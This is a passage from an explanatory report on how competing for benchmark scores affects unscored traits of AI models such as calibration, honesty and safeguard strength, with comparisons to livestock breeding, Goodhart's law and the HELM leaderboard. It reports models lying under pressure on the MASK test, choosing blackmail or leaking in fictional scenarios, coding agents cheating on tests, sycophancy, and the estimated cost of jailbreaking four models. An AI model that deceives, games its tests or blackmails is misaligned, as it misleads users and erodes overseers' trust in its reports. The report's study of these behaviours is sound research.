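|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less accurate, well calibrated | 60% | 60% | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0% |
| More accurate, overconfident | 100% | 90% | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 10% |

Across both language models and image classifiers, better Brier scores correlated with accuracy at more than 0.95. For RMS calibration error, the correlation was only 0.20 for language models and 0.15 for image classifiers. A developer that published a Brier score as its measure of calibration would therefore mostly be reporting accuracy a second time. The score is more useful for comparing calibration methods on one model, whose accuracy stays the same.

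Post-training had a clearer effect on calibration than capability did. Ren and colleagues found that chat models had an RMS calibration error 11.5% higher on average than base models, which have only learned to predict text.

### Newer models and other safety tests

Later studies have also found no general tendency for safety to rise with capability. *PropensityBench* (2025), which measures how readily models choose dangerous actions, found a correlation of about 0.10 between safety and Arena rating.

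*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025 and measured capability with MMLU and GPQA. More capable models completed more customer service tasks (correlation 0.60), but they were also more likely to choose blackmail or leaking in fictional scenarios (correlation between capability and safe behaviour −0.44). With 21 models, chance would produce a correlation at least as far from zero as −0.44 about one time in 20.

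The correlation with capability depended on the scoring rule here too. In R-Judge, one of the safety tests, a model reads records of what agents did and decides whether each record is unsafe. Wang and colleagues found that scores correlated with MMLU at 0.71 when they averaged success on safe and unsafe records, but at only 0.16 when they counted just how often models recognised safe records as safe. On F1, R-Judge's usual headline score, a program that always answers "unsafe" gets 0.69 out of 1. That is higher than five of the 21 models, all of which could tell safe from unsafe records to some extent.

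A model can do well on one safety test and badly on another. Llama 3.1 8B was the safest of 18 models on AgentHarm, which scores how much of a harmful task an agent completes, but it labelled only 4% of the safe records in R-Judge as safe. AgentHarm's score doesn't distinguish a model that refuses a harmful task from one that tries and fails, so a model may look safe because it can't do the task.

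Safety benchmarks often rank the same models differently. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) compared 56 benchmarks and found that those for the same capability ranked models similarly. But benchmarks for refusal, bias and the detection of unsafe content often had correlations near or below zero with others of the same kind. The paper says safety may consist of several distinct properties, so these results don't prove that the benchmarks are badly designed. Whether safety appears to rise with capability can therefore depend on which safety benchmark a researcher picks.

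### Separating lies from errors

TruthfulQA is also flawed as a test of honesty because a model can give a false answer out of ignorance. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) presents a test that separates honesty from accuracy. It defines a lie as a statement that contradicts the model's belief and is meant to make someone accept it as true. A "belief" here is the answer the model gives consistently when nothing in the prompt pushes it to say otherwise.

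Each of the 1,500 examples concerns a fact that testers can check, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5% (it was 11.4%). The test has three steps:

1. The model receives a request that gives it a reason to make a false statement. For instance, it might have to write a press statement for an organisation that wants to hide the true figure.
2. In separate conversations, testers ask the model about the same fact three times in neutral terms. For yes-or-no facts, they also ask two related questions to check that the answers fit together.
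3. Another language model extracts the claim from each reply, and a program compares the statement made under pressure with the belief. It then compares the belief with the truth to measure accuracy.

The honesty score is 100% minus the share of examples in which the model lied. Evasive answers and cases in which the model has no consistent belief don't count as lies. When people labelled 150 examples, their final verdicts matched the automated ones 86.4% of the time.

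Ren and colleagues tested 30 models. In the results they highlight, the share of examples in which a model lied ranged from 26.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63.0% for Grok 2. For 27 models, they also compared the scores with training compute, a rough measure of scale. Larger models tended to be more accurate (a correlation of 0.87) but less honest (−0.60).

The scoring method may account for part of the decline in honesty. A model can be marked as lying only when it has a consistent belief, and larger models have consistent beliefs more often. Suppose two models each lie in half of the examples where they have a consistent belief. If the smaller model has one in 60 of 100 examples and the larger model in 90, they will lie 30 and 45 times, giving honesty scores of 70% and 55%. The larger model would look less honest although it was no more prone to lie.

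### Honesty scores since 2025

Results on newer models no longer follow a single trend. Scale Labs' *MASK* leaderboard uses 500 private examples, and its honesty scores range from about 42% to 96%. With extended reasoning on, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 82% and its successor, Claude Sonnet 4, scored 95%.

*Replicating the MASK benchmark on the latest frontier models*, a blogger's preview of a replication, describes a similar split. Most of the seven newer models tested were about as honest as the original downward trend predicted, or less honest. Two were much more honest than predicted, although they were also among the most accurate. The preview gives no figures and warns that estimates of training compute are uncertain.

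Anthropic's results have moved in both directions. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a set of notes on one of the company's system cards, lists scores of 95.4% for Claude Mythos Preview, 90.3% for Opus 4.6 and 89.1% for Sonnet 4.6. But in September 2026 Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1, then its most capable model, was less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models. It more often followed instructions to say things it knew were false when it judged that doing so would cause little harm.

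xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) gives a lie rate of 43% for Grok 4 and 49% for Grok 4.1 with reasoning, although it also states that training for honesty reduced lying. Sycophancy rose from 7% to 19%. Arena also found Grok 4.1 much less factual than Grok 4.

SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* reports far lower lie rates, 0.67% for Grok 4.5 and 1.90% for Grok 4.6, but on a modified version of MASK that excludes answers in which the model is obviously playing a role. The change addresses a real doubt about the original test, because a model that writes a false press statement on request may just be following instructions. But because the test changed, readers can't tell from these figures how much of the apparent improvement came from more honest models and how much from more lenient grading.

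### The cost of breaking four models' safeguards

Safeguards against misuse vary even more than honesty. The research non-profit FAR.AI ran the same attacks on four leading models to test how well they resisted requests for help with chemical, biological and cyber attacks. Its *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimates what an attacker would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak, defined as a method that works on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a subject area.

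| Model | Estimated cost of a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | None found; more than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None found; more than $14,000 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Less than $300 |
| Grok 4.5 | $58 |

The Grok figure is for a jailbreak that worked in every subject area tested. For cyber attacks alone, the cost was $24. The figures are for an unskilled attacker using FAR.AI's own software, and FAR.AI warns that experts could find many more weaknesses. The two strongest results cover only the attacks FAR.AI tried, so they don't show that those models are secure.

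A developer's own figures can give a very different impression. SpaceXAI reports that Grok 4.5 complied in only 0.73% of the company's standard jailbreak tests. This may still be consistent with FAR.AI's findings, because SpaceXAI averaged over many attacks, most of which failed, whereas an attacker needs just one that works reliably.

Differences in capability do not explain the gap between GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.5. SpaceXAI reports that, with safeguards switched off, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 83.6% on a hacking test and Grok 4.5 scored 79.0%. FAR.AI concludes that security today depends on developers' choices, not on the limits of technology. It attributes the strongest safeguards to more than a year of steady investment and points out that other developers already use defences against every weakness it found.

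Four models are too few to establish a general relationship. Even if protection were unrelated to capability, the two best-protected models would also be the two most capable one time in six.

### What a correlation across models can't show

Every leading model in these studies came from a market where companies already competed on capability. The studies compare weaker models with stronger ones, so none can show how safe the models would have been with less competition or a different headline score.

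Differences between companies can also create a misleading correlation. Suppose Company A's three models score 60, 70 and 80 on capability and 90, 85 and 80 on safety. Company B's models score 30, 40 and 50 on capability and 60, 55 and 50 on safety. Within each company, safety falls as capability rises, but the rank correlation across all six models is 0.54 because all of Company A's models score higher than Company B's on both measures.

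*XL-SafetyBench* (2026) tested ten models in ten languages and compared their scores on general knowledge questions with how often attempts to obtain harmful answers succeeded. Across the 100 combinations, the correlation was −0.47, so attacks succeeded less often where knowledge scores were higher. After the researchers removed the average differences between models and between languages, the correlation was nearly zero (−0.03). A model was no safer in languages where its knowledge scores were unusually high, and the original correlation came from differences between the models and between the languages.

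Small samples add to the problem. Wang and colleagues at first found an apparent trade-off between two safety tests, with a correlation of −0.64 among seven models. With 18 models, the correlation was 0.02, and it ranged from −0.22 to 0.39 depending on which single company was left out.

Release dates can also link safety to capability, because newer models benefit from both larger training budgets and newer safety methods. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* says that safeguards have been improving while models have overtaken PhD-level experts in parts of chemistry and biology. Greater capability may have prompted some of that safety work. FAR.AI mentions a company that delayed a launch until it had stronger biological and cyber safeguards. In such a case, safety and capability rise together because the company saw a danger and acted to reduce it, rather than as a correlated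 response to training for a higher score.

Companies also differ in how much risk they accept. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a critical forum post, reports that xAI released a coding model, Grok Code Fast 1, with a MASK lie rate of 71.9%, although the company's new policy set a limit of 50%. xAI argued that the model was less capable than Grok 4 in dangerous fields and that few people would use it as a general assistant.

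Comparing models from one company removes some of these differences. Anthropic did not consider Claude Opus 5 more capable overall than Fable 5, which is the same underlying model as Mythos 5. Yet in Anthropic's automated tests of misaligned behaviour, Opus 5 did slightly better than Mythos 5.1, which did better than Mythos 5. The most capable model did not do best on these tests, but Anthropic's training methods may also have changed between releases.

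An experiment on a single model can isolate a cause more directly. Ren and colleagues added a short instruction to the MASK prompts telling the model to be honest, which raised Llama 2 7B's honesty score by about 12%. The model had not changed, so greater capability can't explain the improvement.

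## What selection theory predicts and how the cases compare

A developer who keeps the highest-scoring of several model variants also keeps that variant's other traits. Animal breeders have a formula for predicting how much selecting for one trait will change another. A simple version applies to any choice by score, including which model to release.

### The expected shift from keeping the top scorer

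The prediction needs three numbers:

expected shift = r × i × s

Here r is the correlation between the unscored trait and the observed score across the variants. The selection intensity, i, is the number of standard deviations between the winner's score and the average score, and s is the standard deviation of the unscored trait. The formula assumes a straight-line relationship, so a variant one standard deviation above average on the score is, on average, r standard deviations above average on the trait.

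Meta had 27 private variants on Arena before it launched Llama 4. If variants' scores follow a bell curve, the best of 27 will on average score about 2 standard deviations above the mean. Suppose a developer has 27 variants that average 80% on an honesty test, with a standard deviation of 5 points, and picks one by its leaderboard score alone.

| Correlation between honesty and the score | Expected shift in honesty | Expected honesty of the winner |
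|---|---|---|
| −0.3 | −0.3 × 2 × 5 = −3 points | 77% |
| 0 | 0 × 2 × 5 = 0 points | 80% |
| +0.3 | 0.3 × 2 × 5 = +3 points | 83% |

These are averages over many such choices. With a correlation of −0.3, the winner would still be more honest than the average variant about 27% of the time, so a single release is weak evidence about the correlation. The intensity rises more slowly as more variants are tested, from about 1.5 for ten variants to 2.5 for 100 and 3.2 for 1,000.

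Part of any score is luck, such as which questions the test happens to include. If the luck has no connection with honesty, it weakens the correlation:

r = R × √q

R is the correlation between honesty and the variants' true ability, and q is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences in ability. If R is −0.3 and half the variation is luck, r is −0.21 and the expected loss of honesty falls from 3 points to 2.1. If all the variants are equally able, the top scorer is random and expected honesty does not change. Luck also reduces the real gain in ability by the same factor, so the developer still loses as much honesty per point of real improvement.

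However, luck can favour one unscored trait, inconsistency. Suppose five steady agents always solve the same 75 of 100 tasks, while five erratic agents each have a 75% chance of solving any given task. All ten have the same expected pass rate, but there is about a 95% chance that at least one erratic agent will solve more than 75 tasks. A developer who runs each agent once and keeps the top scorer will therefore nearly always choose an erratic one.

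Developers select repeatedly, so small losses could add up. If each round began with the previous winner and produced new variants with the same spread and correlation, five rounds would lower honesty from 80% to 65%. Farm animals provide a long record of what happens to such correlations in practice.

### Side effects in farm animals

Rauw, Kanis and colleagues (1998), in *Undesirable side effects of selection for high production efficiency in farm animals*, reviewed more than 100 studies of poultry, pigs and dairy cattle. Their formula allows for inheritance:

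correlated response = i × h₁ × h₂ × r_g × s

The heritability of the selected trait, h₁², is the share of its variation that comes from genes, and h₂² is the heritability of the other trait. The genetic correlation, r_g, measures how far the same genetic differences affect both traits. Here h₁ corresponds to √q, because an animal's milk yield also depends on its feed and on chance. The formula includes h₂ because offspring inherit only the genetic part of a trait, whereas an exact copy of a model keeps all of its traits.

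Genetic correlations have two causes. One gene may affect several traits, or genes for different traits may be so close on a chromosome that animals usually inherit them together. AI models have rough equivalents. One design change may affect both accuracy and confidence, or two unrelated changes may happen to be in the same variant. A developer can separate unrelated changes by testing each one alone, but this doesn't separate two effects of the same change.

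The clearest side effects were in chickens bred for meat. In one comparison, 9.7% of a 1991 commercial strain died within 42 days, compared with 2.2% of a 1957 strain that breeders had not selected for growth. A leg-bone disorder affected 47.5% of the commercial birds and 1.2% of the others. The two strains came from different populations, so selection may not explain the whole difference. In a more controlled experiment, researchers bred one line for high body weight and another for low. In the heavy line, 17.1% of eggs were defective, compared with 2.4% in the light line.

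Small differences in what breeders selected for could change the side effects. In one pig experiment, selecting for lean growth had no significant effect on reproduction. Selecting for lean growth per unit of feed, however, reduced litter size and birth weight.

The results for dairy cattle were mixed. Genetic studies generally linked higher milk yield with more udder infections and leg problems, but with fewer ovarian cysts. In a selection experiment with 20 Holsteins, the high-yielding cows took 217 days to conceive after calving, compared with 74 for the others. The gap was 11 days in an experiment with 1,056 Jerseys, and another with 625 Holsteins found no significant difference in the trends.

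Data from before 1970 showed little or no association between yield and fertility, but after 1975 studies more often found that high-yielding cows were less fertile. Rauw and colleagues suggest that this kind of conflict arises when traits compete for limited resources. An animal with energy to spare can produce more milk and remain fertile, but one near its limit must take the energy from other functions. The theory predicts that traits outside the breeding goal will suffer first.

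Rauw and colleagues set out to collect undesirable effects, so their review can't show how often selection is harmful. They think desirable side effects probably exist too.

### Dairy fertility before and after it entered the index

The best evidence on cause comes from the University of Minnesota, where researchers have kept one line of Holsteins without selection since 1964 and bred another for milk. *Genome changes due to artificial selection in U.S. Holstein cattle* (Ma, Sonstegard and colleagues, 2019) reports that yield and fertility stayed level in the unselected line, while the selected line followed the national trend. Between 1964 and 2004, annual milk yield rose by 79% to 11,324 kg, and cows came to need about 30 more days to conceive. Feed and management can't be the main reason the lines diverged, because they were the same for both.

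Ma and colleagues also found 198 genes with known roles in fertility in or near the parts of the genome that selection had changed. In those parts, genetic variants that raised milk yield were more likely than elsewhere to lower fertility. Virginia Cooperative Extension (2005) estimates that the national pregnancy rate, the share of non-pregnant cows that conceive in a 21-day period, fell by about 9 percentage points over 40 years. It attributes 5 to 6 of these points to genetic change.

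Breeders then changed what they selected for. The US national breeding index, Net Merit, focused on production until 1994, according to Ag Proud's *Genetic tools have reversed cow fertility decline*. The index then added longevity and a measure of udder health, and the fall in pregnancy rate slowed. Longevity helped because cows that conceive readily tend to stay in the herd longer. In 2003 the index added the pregnancy rate of a bull's daughters. Fertility has since improved, and the average number of inseminations per conception fell from 2.5 in 2010 to 2.0 in 2020.

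Fertility had only 7% of the weight in the 2003 index. VanRaden and Seykora calculated a correlation of 0.98 between the new formula and the old one for recently tested bulls, so the ranking hardly changed. The honesty example shows why a small weight can be enough to stop a decline. Suppose honesty and the score are both measured in standard deviations and have a correlation of −0.3. If the developer adds 0.3 times honesty to the score, expected honesty no longer falls, and the expected gain in the original score drops only from 2 standard deviations to 1.9.

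The 2003 change wasn't the only reason for the recovery. *Changes in genetic selection differentials and generation intervals* (García-Ruiz and Cole, 2016) found that the genetic trend in fertility went from near zero to strongly favourable after breeders began choosing animals by their DNA. *Factors That Optimize Reproductive Efficiency in Dairy Herds* notes that observed fertility has risen more than genetic fertility since 2000, which indicates that better herd management also contributed. AI companies can similarly change a product's behaviour without changing the model, as OpenAI did when it rewrote GPT-4o's system prompt.

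Even the direction of the genetic trend in fertility depended on how researchers measured it. The Council on Dairy Cattle Breeding, which publishes the US genetic evaluations, explains that its old statistical model showed genetic fertility falling, but its revised model shows it rising (CDCB, 2026). The revised model accounts for how long each herd deliberately waits before breeding its cows again. One reason for the review, according to McWhorter, Graham and colleagues (2026), was that traits farmers were selecting for showed unexpected trends. Peñagaricano, Schlesser and Sterry, in *Cow fertility in the post-genomic era*, describe the genetic improvement as slow but steady.

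Norwegian breeders added fertility to the breeding goal for Norwegian Red cattle much earlier, in the early 1970s, according to *Level-biases in estimated breeding values*. *Genetic control of reproduction in dairy cows under grazing conditions* reports that the breed's fertility stayed fairly constant between 1985 and 2005, while dairy cow fertility declined globally. This is consistent with the American experience, although Norwegian Reds are a different breed and gave less milk.

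### Rewarding one task among several

Breeding theory leaves out how a developer chooses to divide its staff and computing power. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) models an employer who can measure only some of a worker's tasks. One of its examples is paying teachers by their pupils' test scores, which critics feared would lead teachers to drill the basic skills tested and neglect curiosity and creative thinking.

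Let t₁ be the worker's effort on the measured task and t₂ the effort on the unmeasured one. If the employer pays more for measured results, t₁ rises. The model implies that:

change in t₂ = −(C₁₂ / C₂₂) × change in t₁

C₁₂ measures how much harder an extra unit of one task makes the other. C₂₂, which is positive, measures how quickly the unmeasured task gets harder as the worker does more of it. Suppose C₂₂ is 1. If C₁₂ is 0.5, each extra unit of measured effort reduces unmeasured effort by half a unit. If C₁₂ is 0, unmeasured effort doesn't change. If C₁₂ is −0.5, the tasks help each other and unmeasured effort rises by half a unit.

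The best reward for each unit of measured performance is:

a = (B₁ − B₂C₁₂/C₂₂) / (1 + ρσ²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂))

B₁ and B₂ are what a little more effort on each task is worth to the employer. C₁₁ is the counterpart of C₂₂ for the measured task, ρ is the worker's dislike of risk, and σ² is the amount of noise in the measurement. Suppose there is no noise, B₁, C₁₁ and C₂₂ are all 1, and C₁₂ is 0.5. If B₂ is also 1, the best reward is 0.5, half what it would be if the tasks were independent. If B₂ is 3, the best reward is −0.5, so the employer would do better to penalise measured output.

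Holmstrom and Milgrom also show that an employer should pay a fixed wage and ignore a good measure of one task when three conditions hold. Each hour spent on that task must leave an hour less for the other, unmeasured task. The job must be worthless without the unmeasured task. The worker must also be willing to do a reasonable amount of work without a bonus and to divide it as the employer asks. When tasks can be separated, in their model, the employer should give those that are easy to measure to one worker and the rest to another.

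An AI company's engineers and computing power are limited, so work on benchmarks may leave less for safety. But the two kinds of work can also help each other, as when greater knowledge reduces hallucination. Unlike the worker in the model, a company has no single employer setting its rewards. Customers, regulators and the press respond to things that leaderboards leave out. None of the cases includes records of a company moving staff or computing power from safety to benchmarks, so this part of the theory remains untested for AI.

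### Four forms of Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law takes its name from the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse when people use them for control. David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant later distinguished four ways in which a measure can fail. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) and *Embedded Agency* (2019) summarise them:

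- **Regressional:** the measure matches the goal imperfectly, so the top scorers are usually less good than they look. A basketball coach who recruits by height alone will miss better players who are slightly shorter.
- **Extremal:** the measure tracks the goal over the usual range but not at extreme values.
- **Causal:** the measure and the goal are correlated, but raising the measure doesn't raise the goal. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of informative answers that also tend to be long. Training a model to write longer answers doesn't make them more informative.
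- **Adversarial:** someone manipulates the measure.

How much harm the regressional form does depends on the errors in the measure. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyses the simple case in which:

measure = goal + error

If the goal and the error both follow bell curves and vary equally, each extra point on the measure represents on average half a point of real progress, so selecting harder still helps, but less than it appears to. If very large errors are much more common than very large values of the goal, the highest scorers can be worse than those just below them.

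Suppose one program in 1,000 exploits a fault in the grader, and this exploit gains more points than any legitimate improvement. A developer who keeps the highest-scoring of ten programs has about a 1% chance of choosing one that uses the exploit, but a developer who does the same with 10,000 programs is almost certain to choose one.

Adversarial failures were not expected in the 2022 study of reward models, because its models were too weak to manipulate the measure. The UK's AI Security Institute has found more recent models trying to do so.

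Goodhart's law is about whether a score still represents its goal, and it doesn't predict what will happen to other traits. *Building less-flawed metrics* (Manheim, 2023) uses basketball to show why intuition is a poor guide to those traits. Tall people and well-coordinated people both tend to be better at the game, but very tall people tend to be less coordinated than moderately tall ones. Similarly, accuracy and honesty can both make a model more useful and still be negatively correlated.

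### Equal scores, luck and contamination

Sometimes a score doesn't determine another trait at all. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training method underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on the usual test but behave differently in real use. They found such differences in areas including image recognition, medicine and language processing, even among models that differed only in the random numbers used in training.

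Underspecification means that a developer may be able to improve an unscored trait without lowering the score, but it doesn't predict whether the trait will rise or fall. If five variants have equal scores and their honesty varies with a standard deviation of 5 points, choosing the most honest one instead of picking at random will raise honesty by about 6 points on average.

Ties are common at the top of leaderboards. *SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) examined a February 2026 version of SWE-bench Verified, which ranked 173 entries by their results on 500 coding tasks. It placed 13 entries in the leading tier because the data could not reliably separate them. Two entries tied for first at 79.2%. When the researchers repeatedly drew new sets from the same tasks, these two came first in 30.5% and 29.0% of the draws, and the third-placed entry in 26.4%.

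The top score is also likely to be too high, because the winner has usually been lucky. Statisticians call this the winner's curse. To estimate its size, Xu and colleagues compared the winner's score in each draw with its score on the full test. They put the inflation at 0.90 points for the two leaders. The top score rose 13 times during 2025, and seven of those rises were smaller than 0.90 points.

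The researchers tested the correction by ranking entries on half of a benchmark's tasks and rescoring the winner on the other half. Across 14 benchmarks, the average error in the winner's score fell from 2.38 points to 0.73. The leading tier grows when they require more certainty, from 13 entries with ranges that cover 80% of the draws to 29 with ranges that cover 99%.

Each entry combines a model with the software around it, and three of the top seven entries used Claude Opus 4.5. Luck may therefore change which software ranks first while the winning model, and its unscored traits, stay the same.

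Contamination, the leak of test questions into training data, is another suspected source of false winners. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (Xiao and Cheng, 2026) compared 47 public models' answers to original test questions with their answers to reworded ones. A model that had only memorised the originals should do worse on the reworded versions. The model rankings on the original and reworded questions had a correlation of 0.997, and no model moved more than three places.

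The method could detect serious contamination. When the researchers added models that others had deliberately trained on the questions from a mathematics test, one fell 17 places on the reworded version and another fell 10. Contamination that raises all scores equally can't change which model a developer or buyer selects. Most of the 47 models were older ones with downloadable weights, such as Llama 2 and Qwen1.5, so the result may not hold for the leading models of late 2026.

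### The cases side by side

In this table, "worse" and "better" describe the unscored property. The last column rates the evidence that pursuing the score caused the change.

| Score | Unscored property | Direction | Size | Likely mechanism | Causal evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image accuracy, 1998 to 2017 | Calibration | Worse | Calibration error on CIFAR-100 rose from 5% to 10–17% | Larger networks and less weight decay | Moderate: experiments on single features |
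| Image accuracy after 2017 | Calibration | Better, then worse | Error on ImageNet about 6%, then 1–2%, then up to 9% | New designs and training recipes | Weak |
| Correct answers in training | Abstention and calibration | Worse | Models declined unsolvable problems up to 80% less often, or more | No reward for admitting ignorance | Strong, but in small models |
| Accuracy of commercial models | Avoiding false answers | Mixed | Gemini 3 Pro to 3.1 Pro: 39 to 23 per 100 questions; Fable 5 to 5.1: 22 to 24 | More knowledge and different readiness to guess | Weak |
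| Arena rating | Factual accuracy | Mixed | Better at OpenAI, level at Anthropic and Google | Votes depend only weakly on accuracy | Weak |
| Win rate after training on Arena data | Academic knowledge | Level | 66.5% to 65.9% on MMLU | Training mainly changed the answers' appeal | Moderate: one small model |
| ChatGPT users' approval | Resistance to sycophancy | Worse, then better | No figure for the faulty update | Changed mix of rewards | Moderate: OpenAI's account |
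| Simulated audience's approval | Truthfulness | Mostly worse | Invented numbers in Qwen's posts: 1.7% to 4.8%; in Llama's: 7.8% to 5.5% | Imitating winning messages | Moderate: no control group |
| Success on trained tasks | Not cheating | Worse | Cheating rate 0.6% for DeepSeek-V3, 13.9% for R1-Zero | Rewards that shortcuts can also earn | Moderate: training differed in several ways |
| Pass rates of leading agents | Not cheating | Mixed | Cheating rates from 0.8% to 62.8% | Companies' training methods | Weak |
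| General capability | Honesty under pressure | Worse, then mixed | Correlation of −0.60 across 27 models in early 2025 | Unclear | Weak |
| Milk yield | Fertility | Worse, then better | About 30 more days to conceive by 2004 | Genes that affect both traits | Strong: unselected herd |

In the clearest declines in AI, the unwanted behaviour itself could earn points. A guess may be right, an undetected shortcut passes the test, and flattery may win a thumbs-up. Abstention and cheating are therefore not strictly unscored, because admitting ignorance or following the rules can directly lower the score. A correlated response doesn't require such a conflict between the score and the desired behaviour, because the side effect could disappear without changing the score.

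Image calibration fits the idea of a correlated response best. The multitask model's explanation, a shortage of effort, is unlikely because temperature scaling could quickly correct much of the overconfidence. Underspecification also fits, since classifiers with equal accuracy often had very different calibration. But neither theory predicts that calibration would improve with vision transformers and then worsen again as models became underconfident.

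Goodhart's law explains more of what happened on Arena. Keeping the luckiest of several private variants is the regressional form, making answers longer or more cheerful without improving their content is the causal form, and rigging votes is the adversarial form. The separate finding that factual accuracy drifted is closer to what the selection formula predicts when accuracy has almost no correlation with the score.

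In the GPT-4o case, changing the balance of rewards seems to have weakened the reward that had restrained flattery. This resembles the multitask model, although the rewards acted directly on GPT-4o and not on how a company divides its labour. The simulated market is harder to explain, because none of the theories predicts that the same training would add invented numbers to Qwen's posts and remove them from Llama's.

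Cheating by coding agents is literally adversarial Goodhart. The theory explains why agents might cheat, but not why some of the strongest agents cheat least.

The table also suggests that training towards a score can do more damage than choosing among finished variants. If a trait has a correlation of −0.3 with the score, picking the highest-scoring of 27 variants lowers the trait by 0.6 standard deviations on average. By contrast, the experiments that rewarded only correct answers removed most of a model's tendency to decline unsolvable problems.

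### Scale, post-training and companies' choices

Larger models may differ from smaller ones for reasons unrelated to leaderboards. Within several families of image classifiers, the larger networks were less well calibrated, and larger language models were less honest in the early MASK results. But developers enlarge models partly to raise their scores, so scale is a separate explanation only to the extent that customers would have wanted larger models even without leaderboards.

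Post-training can change behaviour whatever it rewards. In the experiments that trained agents on dialogues graded for deception, lies became about equally successful whether the training rewarded business results or honesty. Comparing the agents only before and after training for business results would have wrongly suggested that this reward caused the change. Chat models were less well calibrated than base models on average, but that comparison doesn't isolate the effect of a score. The experiments with mathematics problems and confidence rewards are more convincing because they varied the training problems or the reward while keeping the rest of the method similar.

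Companies' product choices probably explain much of the variation among the leading models. Google offers settings at which its Gemini 4 models rarely give false answers, and OpenAI reduced sycophancy after starting to penalise it in training. Neither choice follows from competition on a single accuracy score. Companies may still make such choices to compete more broadly for customers, and the published evidence can't separate that motive from concern about safety, reputation or the law.

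## Leaderboards that report several measures

American dairy breeders helped reverse a long decline in cow fertility by adding fertility to the index they used to choose bulls. Some designers of AI leaderboards have similarly reported several properties of each model. The most ambitious attempt was HELM (Holistic Evaluation of Language Models), which Stanford researchers launched in November 2022.

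### HELM's seven measures

*Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (HELM) (Liang, Bommasani and colleagues, 2022) tested 30 models from 12 organisations on 16 core tasks, such as answering questions, summarising news and detecting toxic comments. Earlier benchmarks had mostly measured accuracy and left other properties to separate tests. HELM measured seven properties on the same tasks wherever possible, so that readers could see trade-offs between the properties.

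| Measure | What it recorded | Tasks covered (of 16) |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Correct answers, or closeness to a reference answer | 16 |
| Calibration | Agreement between confidence and accuracy | 14 |
| Robustness | Accuracy after typos and other small changes to the text | 14 |
| Fairness | Accuracy after changes of dialect, or of words indicating race or gender | 14 |
| Bias | Uneven mention of social groups, or stereotyped links with professions | 12 |
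| Toxicity | Toxic language in the model's own text | 12 |
| Efficiency | Time and computing needed | 16 |

HELM covered 98 of the 112 possible combinations of task and measure. Most of the other 14 made no sense, such as the toxicity of a multiple-choice answer. HELM also made models easier to compare. Before it, the average model had published results on only 17.9% of the core tasks, and some prominent models had no such tasks in common. HELM raised the average to 96%.

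The relationship between accuracy and calibration varied by test. On OpenBookQA, a test of common sense and elementary science, more accurate models had better calibration, with a correlation above 0.8. On HellaSwag, another common-sense test, more accurate models had worse calibration, with a correlation above 0.85 between accuracy and calibration error.

The format of the questions mattered too. Six models were more accurate and better calibrated on HellaSwag when each possible answer appeared in a separate prompt than when all the answers appeared together. For one of them, Meta's OPT, accuracy rose from 30.2% to 79.1%. A developer that published calibration on one test in one format could therefore give a very misleading impression.

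Accuracy, robustness and fairness almost always rose together. One exception was a model from Microsoft and NVIDIA, which was the third most accurate on questions about stories, at 72.6%, but fell to 38.9% when the text contained small changes. Models often did well on one measure of social harm and badly on another. For example, T0++ was the most toxic model in head-to-head comparisons but among the three with the least gender bias.

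### What HELM's successor dropped

*HELM Lite* (Liang, Mai and colleagues, December 2023) introduced a cheaper version of HELM because the original had become cumbersome. The 2022 tests had cost $38,001 in fees for commercial models and used about 19,500 GPU hours. The new version covered only capabilities and added tasks in medicine, law and translation.

It left out calibration because many newer models no longer gave outsiders the probabilities needed to calculate it. Whatever their reasons, developers who withheld these probabilities made an unscored property harder to measure. Testers can still ask a model to state its confidence in words or numbers, but the stated confidence may differ from the probabilities the model uses to choose an answer.

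HELM Lite also dropped robustness and fairness, because the original measures of them had correlated so closely with accuracy. This is a sensible way to save money when ranking models, but it risks missing exceptions like the model that failed on slightly altered stories. The correlation could also weaken if developers found ways to raise accuracy without improving robustness.

Liang and colleagues did not say what would happen to bias, toxicity and efficiency, but they planned a separate safety benchmark with the industry group MLCommons. HELM later put its test of social bias on a safety leaderboard. This brought back some of the separation that HELM was originally designed to avoid.

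About a year after HELM's launch, its newest leaderboard, HELM Lite, ranked models by a single headline score for capability, the mean win rate. This is the share of comparisons with other models that each model won, averaged over the tasks. According to Stanford CRFM's *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM)*, the project has been in maintenance mode since 1 June 2026. The team plans no new evaluations for the official leaderboards, according to systems-analysis.ru's *HELM Benchmark*.

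### Letting users choose the weights

In 2021, Facebook's AI researchers introduced leaderboards on Dynabench, a platform for testing language models, that combined five measures into a "Dynascore" and let each visitor change the weights. The measures were performance (usually a form of accuracy), speed, memory use, fairness and robustness. Ma, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) argue in *Dynaboard* that a fixed ranking serves most users badly, because an engineer who needs a small, fast model has different priorities from a researcher who wants the most accurate one.

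Gigabytes and percentage points can't simply be added together, so the method first estimates an exchange rate. It lists the models in order of performance and calculates, for each neighbouring pair, the difference in memory divided by the difference in performance. The average is the exchange rate for memory, and the other measures get theirs in the same way. The score is then:

Dynascore = Σ weight × (result on the measure / exchange rate)

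Suppose a leaderboard uses only accuracy and the memory a model leaves free on a 16 GB machine. The large model in the table leaves 8 GB less memory free than the medium one and is 6 points more accurate, or 1.33 GB per point. The medium and small models differ by 2 GB and 3 points, or 0.67 GB per point. The average of the two rates is 1 GB per point.

| Model | Accuracy | Free memory | Score with 75% weight on accuracy | With 50% | With 25% |
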